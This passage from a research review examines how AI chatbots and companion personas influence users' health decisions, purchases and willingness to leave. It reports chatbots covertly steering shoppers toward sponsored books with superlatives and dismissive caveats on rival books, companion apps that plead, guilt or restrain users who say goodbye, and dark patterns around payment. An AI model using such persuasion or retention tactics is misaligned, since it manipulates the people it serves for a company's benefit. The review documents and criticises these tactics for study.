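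The trial data don't fully support Luettgau and colleagues' conclusion that people don't adjust their reliance on AI to what is at stake. The trial didn't assign stakes at random, and a lot of high-stakes advice deserves to be followed, such as advice to see a doctor about chest pain. To show that people rely on AI too much when the stakes are high, a study would have to compare responses to good and bad advice at each level of stakes, but this trial contained hardly any bad advice.

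That was partly by design, because a second model checked every reply before the participant saw it and had GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. On later review, 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful, and without the filter 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one. These numbers are rough because the experts whose ratings trained the filter often disagreed about what counts as harmful.

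For half of those who discussed a problem, the model also received their background details, their questionnaire answers and what they had written about the problem. This raised advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%, with an uncertainty interval for the increase from almost nothing to 8 points. Luettgau and colleagues think the advice fitted people's situations better, which would mean the gain came from usefulness, but they didn't measure closeness and so can't rule it out as a cause. In an exploratory analysis, people also followed advice more when the model had flattered them more, although an overall sycophancy score showed no such association. In the DeepMind trial, personalisation at first made people less willing to take advice, but the trial measured willingness rather than what people did.

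Following the advice led to no lasting gain over the hobby group. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In every group, about 6–8% of people moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety. People who followed advice felt better afterwards than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something tend both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is.

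All of this happened in one twenty-minute conversation with a general-purpose assistant. That is long enough for someone to like a chatbot, but hardly long enough to form an attachment in any strict sense.

### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

Participants in the UK trial may have misremembered what they did, or given the answers the researchers seemed to want. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Directional AI Advice* by using hospital records. In June 2025, at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, they offered a randomly chosen half of participating doctors' patients a chatbot to consult before their appointment. The comparison covers 11,666 visits.

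Patients offered the chatbot before a visit used it only 17% of the time. The offer still reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. If the offer changed nothing for patients who ignored it, using the chatbot reduced the share of visits with a prescription by about 27 points (4.6 / 0.17) and raised the share with a test by about 16 points (2.7 / 0.17). These effects are large, but they apply to patients who chose to use the chatbot, who were younger than the rest and more often men.

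The changes matched the chatbot's advice. The chatbot attached a warning to 69.7% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but it recommended tests without any warning 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned medication in 11.4% of their messages, and the chatbot brought it up in 58.9% of its replies.

Chen and colleagues attribute the slant to developers' fear of liability. A patient harmed by a recommended drug might sue the developer, but the patient and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. A patient in Sichuan could therefore unknowingly bring to the doctor a preference that originated in a company's legal worries.

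The study covered 1,192 exchanges from 956 visits, little more than one message and one reply per visit, so there was almost no opportunity for a bond to form. The doctor also had to agree to any change, and the effects appeared mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' views. A plain tool can evidently influence medical care if it reaches people at the right moment.

It is harder to tell whether patients were better off. Overprescribing is common in Chinese hospitals, so many of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed. Patients who had the offer were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, perhaps because they had recovered or gone elsewhere. They also said they were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, though only 13% of patients answered that survey.

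### When the advice is wrong

High rates of advice-following are good news only if the advice is good and people understand it. Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026), in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, summarise a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, that tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, for example see a GP or go to A&E. People who used a chatbot did no better than people who used web searches or their own judgement. (A subheading in the press release calls chatbots "less helpful than search engines", but the result it describes is only that they were no more helpful.)

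The chatbots did well on medical tests when no human user was involved, but people in the trial often didn't know which details to give. Small changes in wording also produced very different answers, and users struggled to separate good suggestions from bad ones in the same reply. The models dated from 2024. Newer ones have more medical knowledge and may also be better at asking for missing details, but the added knowledge is of limited help when a user doesn't think to mention an important symptom, such as a stiff neck.

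Newer products still make serious mistakes. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots advise patients on seeking care, cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. The service recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of written cases that were clearly emergencies, and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Researchers chose these cases, so the rates don't show how often real users get bad advice.

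According to a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench*, 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year, and 41% of those users said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. Chatbots could therefore influence that decision for about one in eight US adults.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Accounts of the worst outcomes come from individual lawsuits, which present one side's allegations. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its personas. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, had become his confidant and contributed to his death.

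Cases like these are good evidence of what can happen, particularly when the chat logs survive, but not of how often it happens. Families sue after a disaster, while nobody records when a chatbot persuades someone to call a helpline. The cases also don't establish what part the user's attachment to the persona played. A boy may spend hours with a persona because he is already in despair, and the conversations may then make things worse, help for a while, or both.

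Serious harm can also occur without a bond. In 2025, doctors in the United States described a man who had asked ChatGPT about salt and, acting on what he took to be the answer, replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide. He was hospitalized with bromide poisoning. Nothing in the case suggests that he was fond of the chatbot.

Trials can't easily fill this gap. Luettgau and colleagues studied short conversations with the general population, partly for ethical reasons, so the low rate of harmful replies in their trial doesn't show that a suicidal teenager would be safe. No trial appears to have given people in crisis a warmer or colder persona and recorded whether they sought help, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve one. Legislators who now require companion apps to have crisis protocols are acting without that evidence.

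### Vaccines, screening and medication

Several health services have tried to make their chatbots more likeable so that people will follow their advice. Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, tested a chatbot meant to help Black women in the United States book breast cancer screening. They showed women aged 40 to 74 an animated preview in which a persona called Ebony was either a doctor or a breast cancer survivor, and either polite or direct. A control version gave the same information without a persona.

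The polite doctor persona scored highest on both trust and women's intention to use the chatbot. This suggests that friendly expertise matters more than shared experience, at least on first impression. Some women liked seeing a Black persona, while others found it stereotyped or patronising. However, a short preview can't create a bond, and the study couldn't record whether anyone had a mammogram.

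In *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention*, Lan, Zhu and Cheng (2026) separately examined how competent people found Florence, a World Health Organization (WHO) chatbot, and how emotionally connected they felt to it. People who gave higher ratings on either measure tended to see the WHO as more committed to dialogue, which was associated with a stronger intention to get vaccinated. But people who already trust the WHO and want the vaccine will probably rate its chatbot highly on every measure, so these prior attitudes may explain the associations.

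The same limit applies to much of the research on vaccine chatbots. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* cites two reviews in which chatbots improved people's attitudes to vaccination and their intention to get vaccinated. Intention is useful, but it protects people from influenza only if they act on it.

The result for medication is more impressive. *Evidence of Efficacy of the My Personal Health Guide Mobile Phone App* describes a randomised trial with young African American men who have sex with men and take HIV drugs. The app used a relational agent, a character designed to build a working relationship with the user. After a month, men given this app had nearly four times the odds of taking at least 80% of their medication, compared with men given a food safety app. If the effect lasts, it matters a great deal because HIV treatment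 depends on taking the drugs consistently.

The trial can't show that the character's relationship with the men was responsible, because the two apps differed in almost everything, including whether they dealt with HIV. The same paper mentions an earlier trial by Rubin and colleagues in which a relational agent talked to US veterans about their drinking. The agent strengthened their motivation to change, and they were more likely to get a referral for further help, but over three months their drinking fell no faster than the control group's.

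### A coach designed to be liked

In 2002, long before language models, researchers ran the study that comes closest to varying users' bond with a persona while keeping the advice the same. Bickmore, Gruber and Picard (2005), in *Establishing the computer–patient working alliance in automated health behavior change interventions*, gave people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a 30-day exercise programme on their home computers. In two of the three groups, an animated coach called Laura talked to them for a few minutes each day, and they answered mostly by picking from menus.

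Laura coached two of the three groups. With one, she talked only about exercise. With the other, she gave the same coaching but also made small talk, joked, sympathised and asked participants about their relationship with her. The third group followed the programme without her. The analysis covers 91 people, 60 of whom had a version of Laura.

People coached by the friendly Laura scored higher on a measure of their bond with her than the other group did (4.64 against 4.33 near the end of the month), and they were more eager to continue working with her. But they didn't exercise more. Near the end, the friendly group averaged 6.22 days with at least half an hour of activity, compared with 6.25 in the other group. The friendly group also reached 10,000 steps on slightly fewer days, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

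This trial is too small to settle the matter. The friendly manner raised the bond score by only about a third of a standard deviation. Even if the 0.6 from the fitness influencer survey were a true effect and applied to exercise itself, the friendly Laura would have increased exercise by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small takes several hundred people in each group, and Bickmore and colleagues had about 30 in each. Most of their participants were also students at MIT, who may need little encouragement to finish a programme.

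The interviews suggest that having to report to Laura every day may also motivate people, whether or not she jokes with them. One participant found "a little motivation to exercise knowing that Laura would ask", and people who had the businesslike Laura also felt bad when they had to tell her that they hadn't exercised. But some people preferred Laura to a human trainer because they felt less guilty about letting her down, so a persona may exert less of this pressure than a person would.

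In a later experiment, reported in *Human cues in eHealth to promote lifestyle change*, Cohen Rodrigues, de Buisonjé and colleagues (2024) gave 121 young adults a scripted text coach for three weeks. For some, the coach showed empathy, joked and talked about itself, and for some it had a human face and used emoticons. Neither set of cues made participants feel they had a better working relationship with the coach, and those who got the face and emoticons replied on fewer days.

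People who reported a better relationship with the coach replied on more days, and Cohen Rodrigues and colleagues take this as confirmation that the relationship helps people keep going. But keeping going may instead have improved how people rated the relationship. The researchers measured it only on day 22, when the programme was over, and someone who had enjoyed the programme and kept replying would naturally remember the coach more kindly than someone who had lost interest in the first week. The number of days on which people replied also doesn't show whether they walked further.

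Warmth may still make people less critical of what they are told. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six general-knowledge questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could look anything up. Those with a warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than those with a neutral one. If the same happens with health questions, warmth could do harm by making people more likely to accept bad advice. But people may check more carefully when a question concerns their own body than when it concerns plant biodiversity. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not make advice about personal conflicts significantly more persuasive.

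None of these participants had months to grow attached. Kirk and colleagues varied an AI's warmth for a month, but their reliance score doesn't measure compliance separately. No study has yet shown that attachment to an AI persona makes people follow health advice. Convenience and apparent competence are enough to explain the large effects in the UK and Sichuan. Whether a long bond adds to these effects is still unknown, because hardly anyone has studied it.

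If attachment affects health decisions, it may do so mainly by keeping people in the conversation. The clearest effects of making Laura friendly were that people liked her and wanted to keep working with her. Suppose Daniel acts on three out of four of Maya's suggestions and would do the same with any competent chatbot. If his fondness for her keeps him talking for a year instead of a month, and she makes suggestions at a steady rate, he will act on 12 times as many of them. A trial that measured only the share of suggestions he followed would find no effect of attachment.

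## Influence on purchases

Influencers make their living by recommending products to people who feel they know them. Marketing researchers have studied for years whether that feeling leads people to buy, and their results are a reasonable starting point for understanding AI personas. They have learned much more about what followers say they would buy than about what followers actually buy.

### Influencers, intentions and sales

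*Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024) combined 1,531 effect sizes from 251 papers. The closest factors it examined to parasocial relationships, which it did not pool directly, were how strongly followers identified with an influencer, how much she seemed to communicate with them, how much she revealed about herself and how credible they found her. The table gives the average correlation of each factor with three outcomes, with the number of results in brackets.

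| | Purchase intention | Purchase behaviour | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification with the influencer | 0.54 (38) | 0.42 (3) | 0.08 (1) |
| Influencer's communication | 0.43 (11) | 0.51 (13) | 0.11 (3) |
| Influencer's self-disclosure | 0.47 (7) | no results | no results |
| Influencer's credibility | 0.51 (86) | 0.49 (21) | 0.09 (1) |

The strong results in the first two columns probably rely heavily on self-reports. A follower who likes an influencer will tend to answer generously about her credibility, her friendliness and the chance of buying what she recommends. Sales figures avoid this problem, and their correlations are close to zero and not statistically significant. There are too few results to show that influencers fail to sell products. The interval for communication runs from −0.11 to 0.31, so a commercially useful effect is still possible. Sales also depend on price and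 product quality.

Experiments show cause and effect more clearly because the researcher decides who sees which ad. Of 39 experiments with 13,766 participants in total, 17 compared an influencer's ad with one from the brand alone. The influencer's ad was slightly more persuasive on average, by 0.16 standard deviations. At that difference, a person who saw the influencer's ad would be more persuaded than a person who saw the brand's ad about 55% of the time. In the experiments that compared influencers with celebrities, the two were about equally persuasive (a difference of 0.07, not significant). These experiments mainly measured attitudes and intentions, so they don't establish the effect on sales either.

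Influencers with small followings were less persuasive than celebrities, while those with very large followings were more persuasive than celebrities. If personal contact drove sales, we might expect the opposite, since an influencer with 5,000 followers can answer them far more easily than one with five million. But only four results concern small influencers, and three of those come from one research team. Participants who see a single post in an experiment also haven't had years of contact with the influencer.

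### Recognising a sales pitch

Consumers have some defence against this influence. Friestad and Wright argued in 1994 that people build up persuasion knowledge, or beliefs about sellers' goals and tactics. Someone watching a friendly video about skincare may notice a discount code, realise that the brand is paying, and trust the praise less.

Disclosure labels help people recognise ads, as intended, but on average people still intend to buy about as much as they would without a label. In Pan and colleagues' data, sponsorship disclosure correlated at 0.36 with persuasion knowledge but at only 0.06 with purchase intention, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.16. Pan and colleagues suggest that followers have come to accept sponsorship as a normal part of what influencers do. A label may also make an influencer look honest, which would offset some of the suspicion.

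A bond could weaken this defence. Followers who identified with an influencer tended to have less persuasion knowledge about her posts, though the simple correlation (−0.15, from five results) fell just short of significance. Pan and colleagues found little support for their further proposal that followers are slower to see the sales pitch when an influencer talks with them, because she seems to be giving friendly advice. Communication had no significant correlation with persuasion knowledge, and in their combined statistical model, influencers who interacted and disclosed more aroused more of it.

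Ads are harder to recognise in a chatbot's replies than on television, where programmes stop for commercials, because a chatbot can describe a sponsored product in the same paragraph and tone as its answer to a question. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Tang and colleagues in which people often missed personalised ads inside a chatbot's replies. When the chatbot disclosed the ads, people trusted it less and found the ads more intrusive. A company that wants users to trust its persona therefore has a reason not to disclose sponsorship.

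Language models are also good at writing ads. In an experiment with 800 people, Meguellati and colleagues found that participants preferred the AI's ad to one by human experts 59.1% of the time. Participants who correctly identified the AI's ads liked them less, but the AI's ads still did better overall. Preferring an ad doesn't necessarily lead to buying the product.

### Choosing a book with a sponsored chatbot

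The most direct evidence on chatbots as sellers comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 people in the United States, all regular e-book readers, to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. A fifth of the books that each person saw were sponsored, and the researchers picked these at random from the titles that matched the person's request. There were five versions of the shop:

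- Search: an ordinary search page listed ten books at a time, with two undisclosed sponsored books at the top.
- Chat with placement: a chatbot showed five books for each search, put the sponsored one first and described them all neutrally.
- Chat with persuasion: the display was the same, but the researchers had instructed the model to talk people into choosing the sponsored books.
- Persuasion with a label: participants also read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw "Sponsored" next to those books.
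- Hidden persuasion: the model had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

Each chatbot user got one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The results didn't differ significantly between models, so the behaviour isn't limited to one company's product.

People chose sponsored books much more often when a chatbot tried to persuade them. With search, 22.4% chose one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that only put sponsored books first, and 61.2% with one that argued for them. The table shows what these rates would mean for 100 shoppers in each version.

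| | Choose a sponsored book | More than chance would give | Detection score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Chat with placement | 27 | 7 | 3.6 |
| Chat with persuasion | 61 | 41 | 17.9 |
| Persuasion with a label | 56 | 36 | 35.1 |
| Hidden persuasion | 41 | 21 | 9.5 |

If a shop switched its chatbot from describing books neutrally to persuading shoppers, about 34 more shoppers in every 100 would choose a sponsored book. Chatting instead of searching made no significant difference by itself. The increase came from the instruction to sell, which shoppers never see.

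With the label and warning, the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored product fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with anything from 12 or 13 fewer sponsored choices per 100 shoppers to one more, so labels may help somewhat. The researchers also ran the label version in February 2026, a few weeks after the version without labels, so shoppers were not assigned to the two versions purely at random. Still, more than half of the people who saw the label chose a sponsored product, so the result would have to be wrong by a large margin for the label to be adequate protection.

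### How the models steered people

Salvi and colleagues examined the chats and found that the models used superlatives for nearly every sponsored book. The models also tied sponsored books to the shopper's tastes much more often than they did other books, and wrote an average of 67 more words about them. They rarely made outright false claims.

In the tactics most closely associated with success, the models added caveats to the books that weren't sponsored, or described them so flatly that they sounded unappealing. For example, if a shopper asks for a crime novel set in Scotland, the model might call the sponsored novel "a gripping, atmospheric masterpiece, perfect for someone who loves Ian Rankin" and a better-reviewed rival "a detective story; some readers may find it slow". The shopper can check the praise against reviews, but she has little reason to look up a book that already sounds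 dull.

The researchers did not assign these tactics, so they can't be sure which ones changed people's minds. The model might have used more of them on shoppers who seemed easily led. But the hidden-persuasion chatbots used most of the tactics less and sold fewer sponsored books.

### What shoppers noticed, and what they kept

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who had noticed nothing. Only 22.3% of people in the persuasion version reported any bias, and those who did identified the sponsored books with 80.1% accuracy. When the persuasion was hidden, only 14.6% noticed any promotion.

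The label version's score of 35.1 is harder to interpret, because it seems very low for people who had just seen the word "Sponsored" beside the books. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the label but didn't connect it to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have answered no because they didn't consider an openly labelled ad a bias.

Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, since those talked into a book valued it as much as anyone else did.

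That interpretation is generous. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and most people in every group gave theirs up for a dollar, so few can have wanted it much. The sponsored books were also a random selection of suitable titles, so shoppers who were steered to one got a book that suited them about as well as the others would have. Real sponsors, however, pay for promotion whether or not the product suits the customer.

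The researchers then told participants about the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book barely changed in the search version. It fell by 3.2 percentage points among people whose chatbot had only placed sponsored books first, and by about 5 points in all three persuasion versions. Only about 35% had kept their book to begin with, so a 5-point fall means that roughly one in seven of them changed their minds.

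The people who had seen labels changed their minds just as often, although they should already have known about the promotion. Hearing that a chatbot had tried to manipulate them evidently affected them differently from seeing "Sponsored" on a book cover.

These results cover only one kind of cheap product. It is presumably easier to change someone's choice of thriller than their choice of pension. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, so they relied on the chatbot more than real customers would.

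### Would a familiar persona sell more?

Participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment were new to the chatbot, and the median session, including the questionnaires, took about 11 minutes. The experiment shows that an assistant can steer purchases without any bond, but it doesn't test whether attachment strengthens this effect.

Attachment could make a user more or less likely to trust a persona's product recommendations. After months of conversation, Daniel might not think to question Maya when she mentions a brand of magnesium tablets. But he knows how she normally talks, so sudden enthusiasm for one brand might seem odd to him, and he might be angrier than a stranger would be if he found out that the manufacturer had paid for it. Salvi and colleagues also think repeated contact could build trust or scepticism.

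To test whether attachment to an AI persona affects purchases, researchers could randomly assign people to a warm or a cold persona for a month, then have every persona recommend the same product in the same words. Another group would get the recommendation from a persona they had just met. The study would have to measure purchases made with people's own money, because intentions to buy are a poor proxy for sales. Comparing a virtual influencer's long-standing followers with strangers would be easier, but the followers chose to follow the character and may simply like what it advertises.

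The charity task in Kirk and colleagues' trial came close to this design. Participants could give away part of a bonus, and they made that decision with a persona whose warmth the researchers had assigned. The decision involved real money, though it wasn't a purchase. The researchers left the results for a separate paper.

### Selling the relationship itself

Companion apps can make money by charging for the relationship itself, without recommending other companies' products. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined how five of the most popular apps do this (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky). Following a script, one researcher signed up for each app, explored the free version, and then bought some in-app currency and a subscription. Others annotated recordings of these sessions, partly to look for dark patterns, designs that steer or mislead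 users for the company's benefit and at the user's expense.

Annotators recorded 276 instances of dark patterns across the five apps, many of them involving payment. The individual examples are more informative than the exact count, because annotators sometimes disagreed about whether something was a dark pattern or ordinary marketing.

Subscription screens often appear when the user is curious about the character. In Paradot, the researcher saw a message that the character was forming memories, but anyone who clicked to read them first got an offer to upgrade. Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screen. Linky gives out its free daily currency on the subscription page, so anyone collecting it sees the prices again.

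All five apps use an in-app currency, which users buy with real money and spend on gifts and upgrades, such as clothes for the character or better AI-generated images. The currency makes it harder for users to keep track of how much they are spending, and leftover coins give them a reason to come back. In Replika, the companion responds happily when the user buys something for it. Paradot charges more for white skin tones than for any others.

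Three of the apps (Replika, Linky and Paradot) also award users points or levels for certain actions in the app, and higher levels can unlock features such as more "intimacy" with the character. If Maya's app worked this way, Daniel couldn't easily tell whether she had become more affectionate because of what he told her about his father or because he had logged in ten days in a row.

Sexual content is another way of keeping users interested, but the amount varied widely between apps. Linky accounted for 24 of the 32 instances of erotic or objectifying material, and Replika for none. Linky also sent dozens of notifications a day, which were mostly suggestive and difficult to turn off. The researcher had registered as a man interested in women, so other users might see different content. HiWaifu also opens with sexualised images, and it earns money from attention more directly by playing a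 full-screen video ad whenever the user opens a chat.

When told that the researcher planned to cancel and delete the app, most characters expressed sadness or asked why. These replies are a sales tactic as well as an obstacle to leaving.

Rauh and colleagues tested the apps in November 2025, and companies change them often, so their findings may be out of date. Their method also can't measure how users respond. They had no data on spending, so we don't know whether the most attached users pay the most, or whether a smiling avatar leads to more subscriptions than a blank screen. It plausibly does, since companies would otherwise have little reason to use one.

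Paying for company one enjoys is not wrong in itself. Many people pay a dance partner or private tutor whom they also like. It becomes a problem when the price appears only after the user has put in weeks of conversation, or when the persona the user confides in also does the selling. In Salvi and colleagues' shop, someone who disliked the chatbot's suggestion could choose another book, but a user who wants to keep talking to one particular persona can buy access only from the company that runs it.

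### Advertising in ChatGPT

General-purpose assistants reach far more people than companion apps do, and the largest of them now carries ads. OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. By comparison, all companion apps together were on track to earn $120 million in 2025, according to a press report cited by Rauh and colleagues.

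In October, OpenAI said in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that more than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT ads so far and that the ads were available in 89 countries. (The Information counted 83.) ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and ads help pay for the free version. Google also began putting ads in its AI search summaries in 2024.

OpenAI promises that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) summarises the company's October statement, which says that ads are clearly labelled and that a new picture format keeps them separate from the images users ask ChatGPT to create. OpenAI also has safeguards that assess whether a conversation is suitable for advertising, and it says these help keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable or sensitive moments.

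EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that ChatGPT uses one system to write the reply and another to pick the ad, so a fault in the advertising system doesn't delay the answer. But the advertising system uses the conversation. It turns the context into search queries and numerical representations to find matching ads, and it has a language model interpret the chat and nominate candidates. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that the system infers what the user wants from several messages and runs an auction for the ad space.

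A woman who tells ChatGPT over several messages that she feels tired and has put on weight should get the same answer she would have got without advertising, but she may see an ad based partly on what she said. Advertisers seem to find this valuable. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, one measurement firm found that WeightWatchers spent 15.3% less per new customer on ChatGPT than on paid search. The firm is a business partner of OpenAI and credited sales to ads without a controlled comparison, so some of those customers might have signed up anyway.

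If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT's ads should behave more like the sponsored placements in Salvi and colleagues' experiment than like the chatbot that argued for sponsored products. There were 27 sponsored choices per 100 shoppers with the placements and 61 with the chatbot, so it matters a great deal whether OpenAI keeps the promise, but outsiders can't easily check. Salvi and colleagues point out that an auditor would need to know a system's objectives and see its logs, which companies normally keep private.

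In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, a newer product that comes closer to active persuasion. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that someone who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. Keeping ads out of ChatGPT's own answers does not limit what the seller's agent may argue. It should be clearer who is speaking than it was in the bookshop, because the user has clicked on an ad first. But more than half of the shoppers who had a warning and a label still chose a sponsored book.

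OpenAI says its safeguard for vulnerable moments assesses whether a conversation is appropriate for ads. This may also miss the effects of a bond that carries over from one conversation to the next. Someone could talk to ChatGPT about his divorce on Monday and see no ads, then ask it about mattresses on Tuesday and see some. If Monday's conversation made him trust ChatGPT more, he will probably still trust it on Tuesday, and some of that trust may extend to the ads.

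## What makes a persona hard to leave

In principle, a user who dislikes a persona's sales pitch can end the conversation or give up the relationship for good. Researchers have run experiments on ending a conversation, but the evidence on ending a relationship comes mostly from what users write online after a company changes or withdraws a persona.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), a largely speculative analysis, lists the lack of natural endpoints among the traits that could make these relationships harmful. Human friendships often fade when somebody moves away or has children, but nothing similar happens to an AI persona. Single conversations also lack a natural endpoint. A television programme finishes and a friend eventually has to leave, but an AI persona can always keep talking, so the user has to be the one to stop.

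### Six ways to answer a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which signals to the app that they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chat records, and more often in longer conversations.

The researchers audited six popular apps to find out how they respond when a user says goodbye. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user and wrote four messages to the character, and the researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 real replies from each app, starting a new conversation for each, and two of the researchers classified the replies.

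Of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps, 374 (37.4%) used at least one of six tactics that the researchers consider manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, used none, so the share for all 1,200 replies is 31%.

| Tactic | Share of the manipulative replies | Example |
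|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" |
| Implying that leaving hurts the persona | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | "By the way I took a selfie today" |
| Restraining the user in the story | 13% | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" |
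| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | The character carries on with the earlier topic |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

The most common tactic is also one of the mildest, and resembles what many hosts say to departing guests. If real conversations contain goodbyes about as often as the chat records did, these tactics would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations, so someone who chatted once a day would encounter one every two or three weeks. The audit covers only the apps' messages to new users after four exchanges, so the real figure could be higher or lower after months of shared history.

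### What "14 times" measures

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults in total. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. They then had to send a goodbye, and the researchers randomly assigned Jessie's reply, which was either a friendly farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. After that, people could leave at once or go on chatting for up to ten minutes. (They received extra pay for the extra time, but didn't know this beforehand.)

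The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read one such reply from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something to miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
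| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Hurt persona | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The claim that manipulative farewells boost engagement "by up to 14×" is based on message counts. Hinting that Jessie had one more thing to say raised the average by 3.37 messages, between 14 and 15 times the 0.23 that people sent after a neutral farewell. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone answers a neutral farewell. People stayed about 80 seconds longer. Part of the increase was built into the tactic, since people had to write back to find out what Jessie wanted to say.

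Much of this engagement consisted of people trying to leave. The researchers examined 250 conversations that continued after one of the tactics, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite. After Jessie pleaded not to be left alone, one participant assured her, "You have been more than enough."

Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity accounted for some of the extra time and messages after the hint. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after every tactic, but not for extra time, which suggests that angry participants sent short, sharp answers such as "weirdo...". Enjoyment explained none of these increases. In a second experiment, which tested only the hint, people expected to enjoy continuing about as much as after a neutral farewell (roughly 57 out of 100 in both cases), but they were more curious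 (about 68, compared with 51). A company therefore can't cite the extra minutes as proof that people enjoyed themselves. The role of these feelings is less certain than the tactics' effect on engagement.

That experiment also varied how long people had talked to the companion beforehand, and the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15. As with the chatbot that sold books, the influence didn't need a bond. But people don't form much of a bond in 15 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bond would increase the influence.

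The risk to companies depends on how obvious the tactic is. People who read the restraint or the hurt plea were much more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and hold the company liable. The hint, which kept people longest, had no significant effect on any of these ratings. A company that compared farewells by time spent and complaints received would probably keep the hint. But participants were rating a one-line exchange with a fictional app, and users who have grown fond of a persona might find it sweet that the persona seems to want them to stay.

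### When the persona acts hurt

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that a persona that acts hurt holds on to users through two systems that psychologists distinguish. The attachment system leads people to seek comfort when they are distressed, and the caregiving system leads them to comfort others who seem distressed. A fan may take comfort from a celebrity, but a persona can also tell a particular user that it can't cope without him, which a celebrity doesn't do. If a persona named Maya says she dreads being alone tonight, a user named Daniel would give up a source of comfort by logging off, and he would also seem to be abandoning someone who needs him. De Freitas calls this caregiving-system capture.

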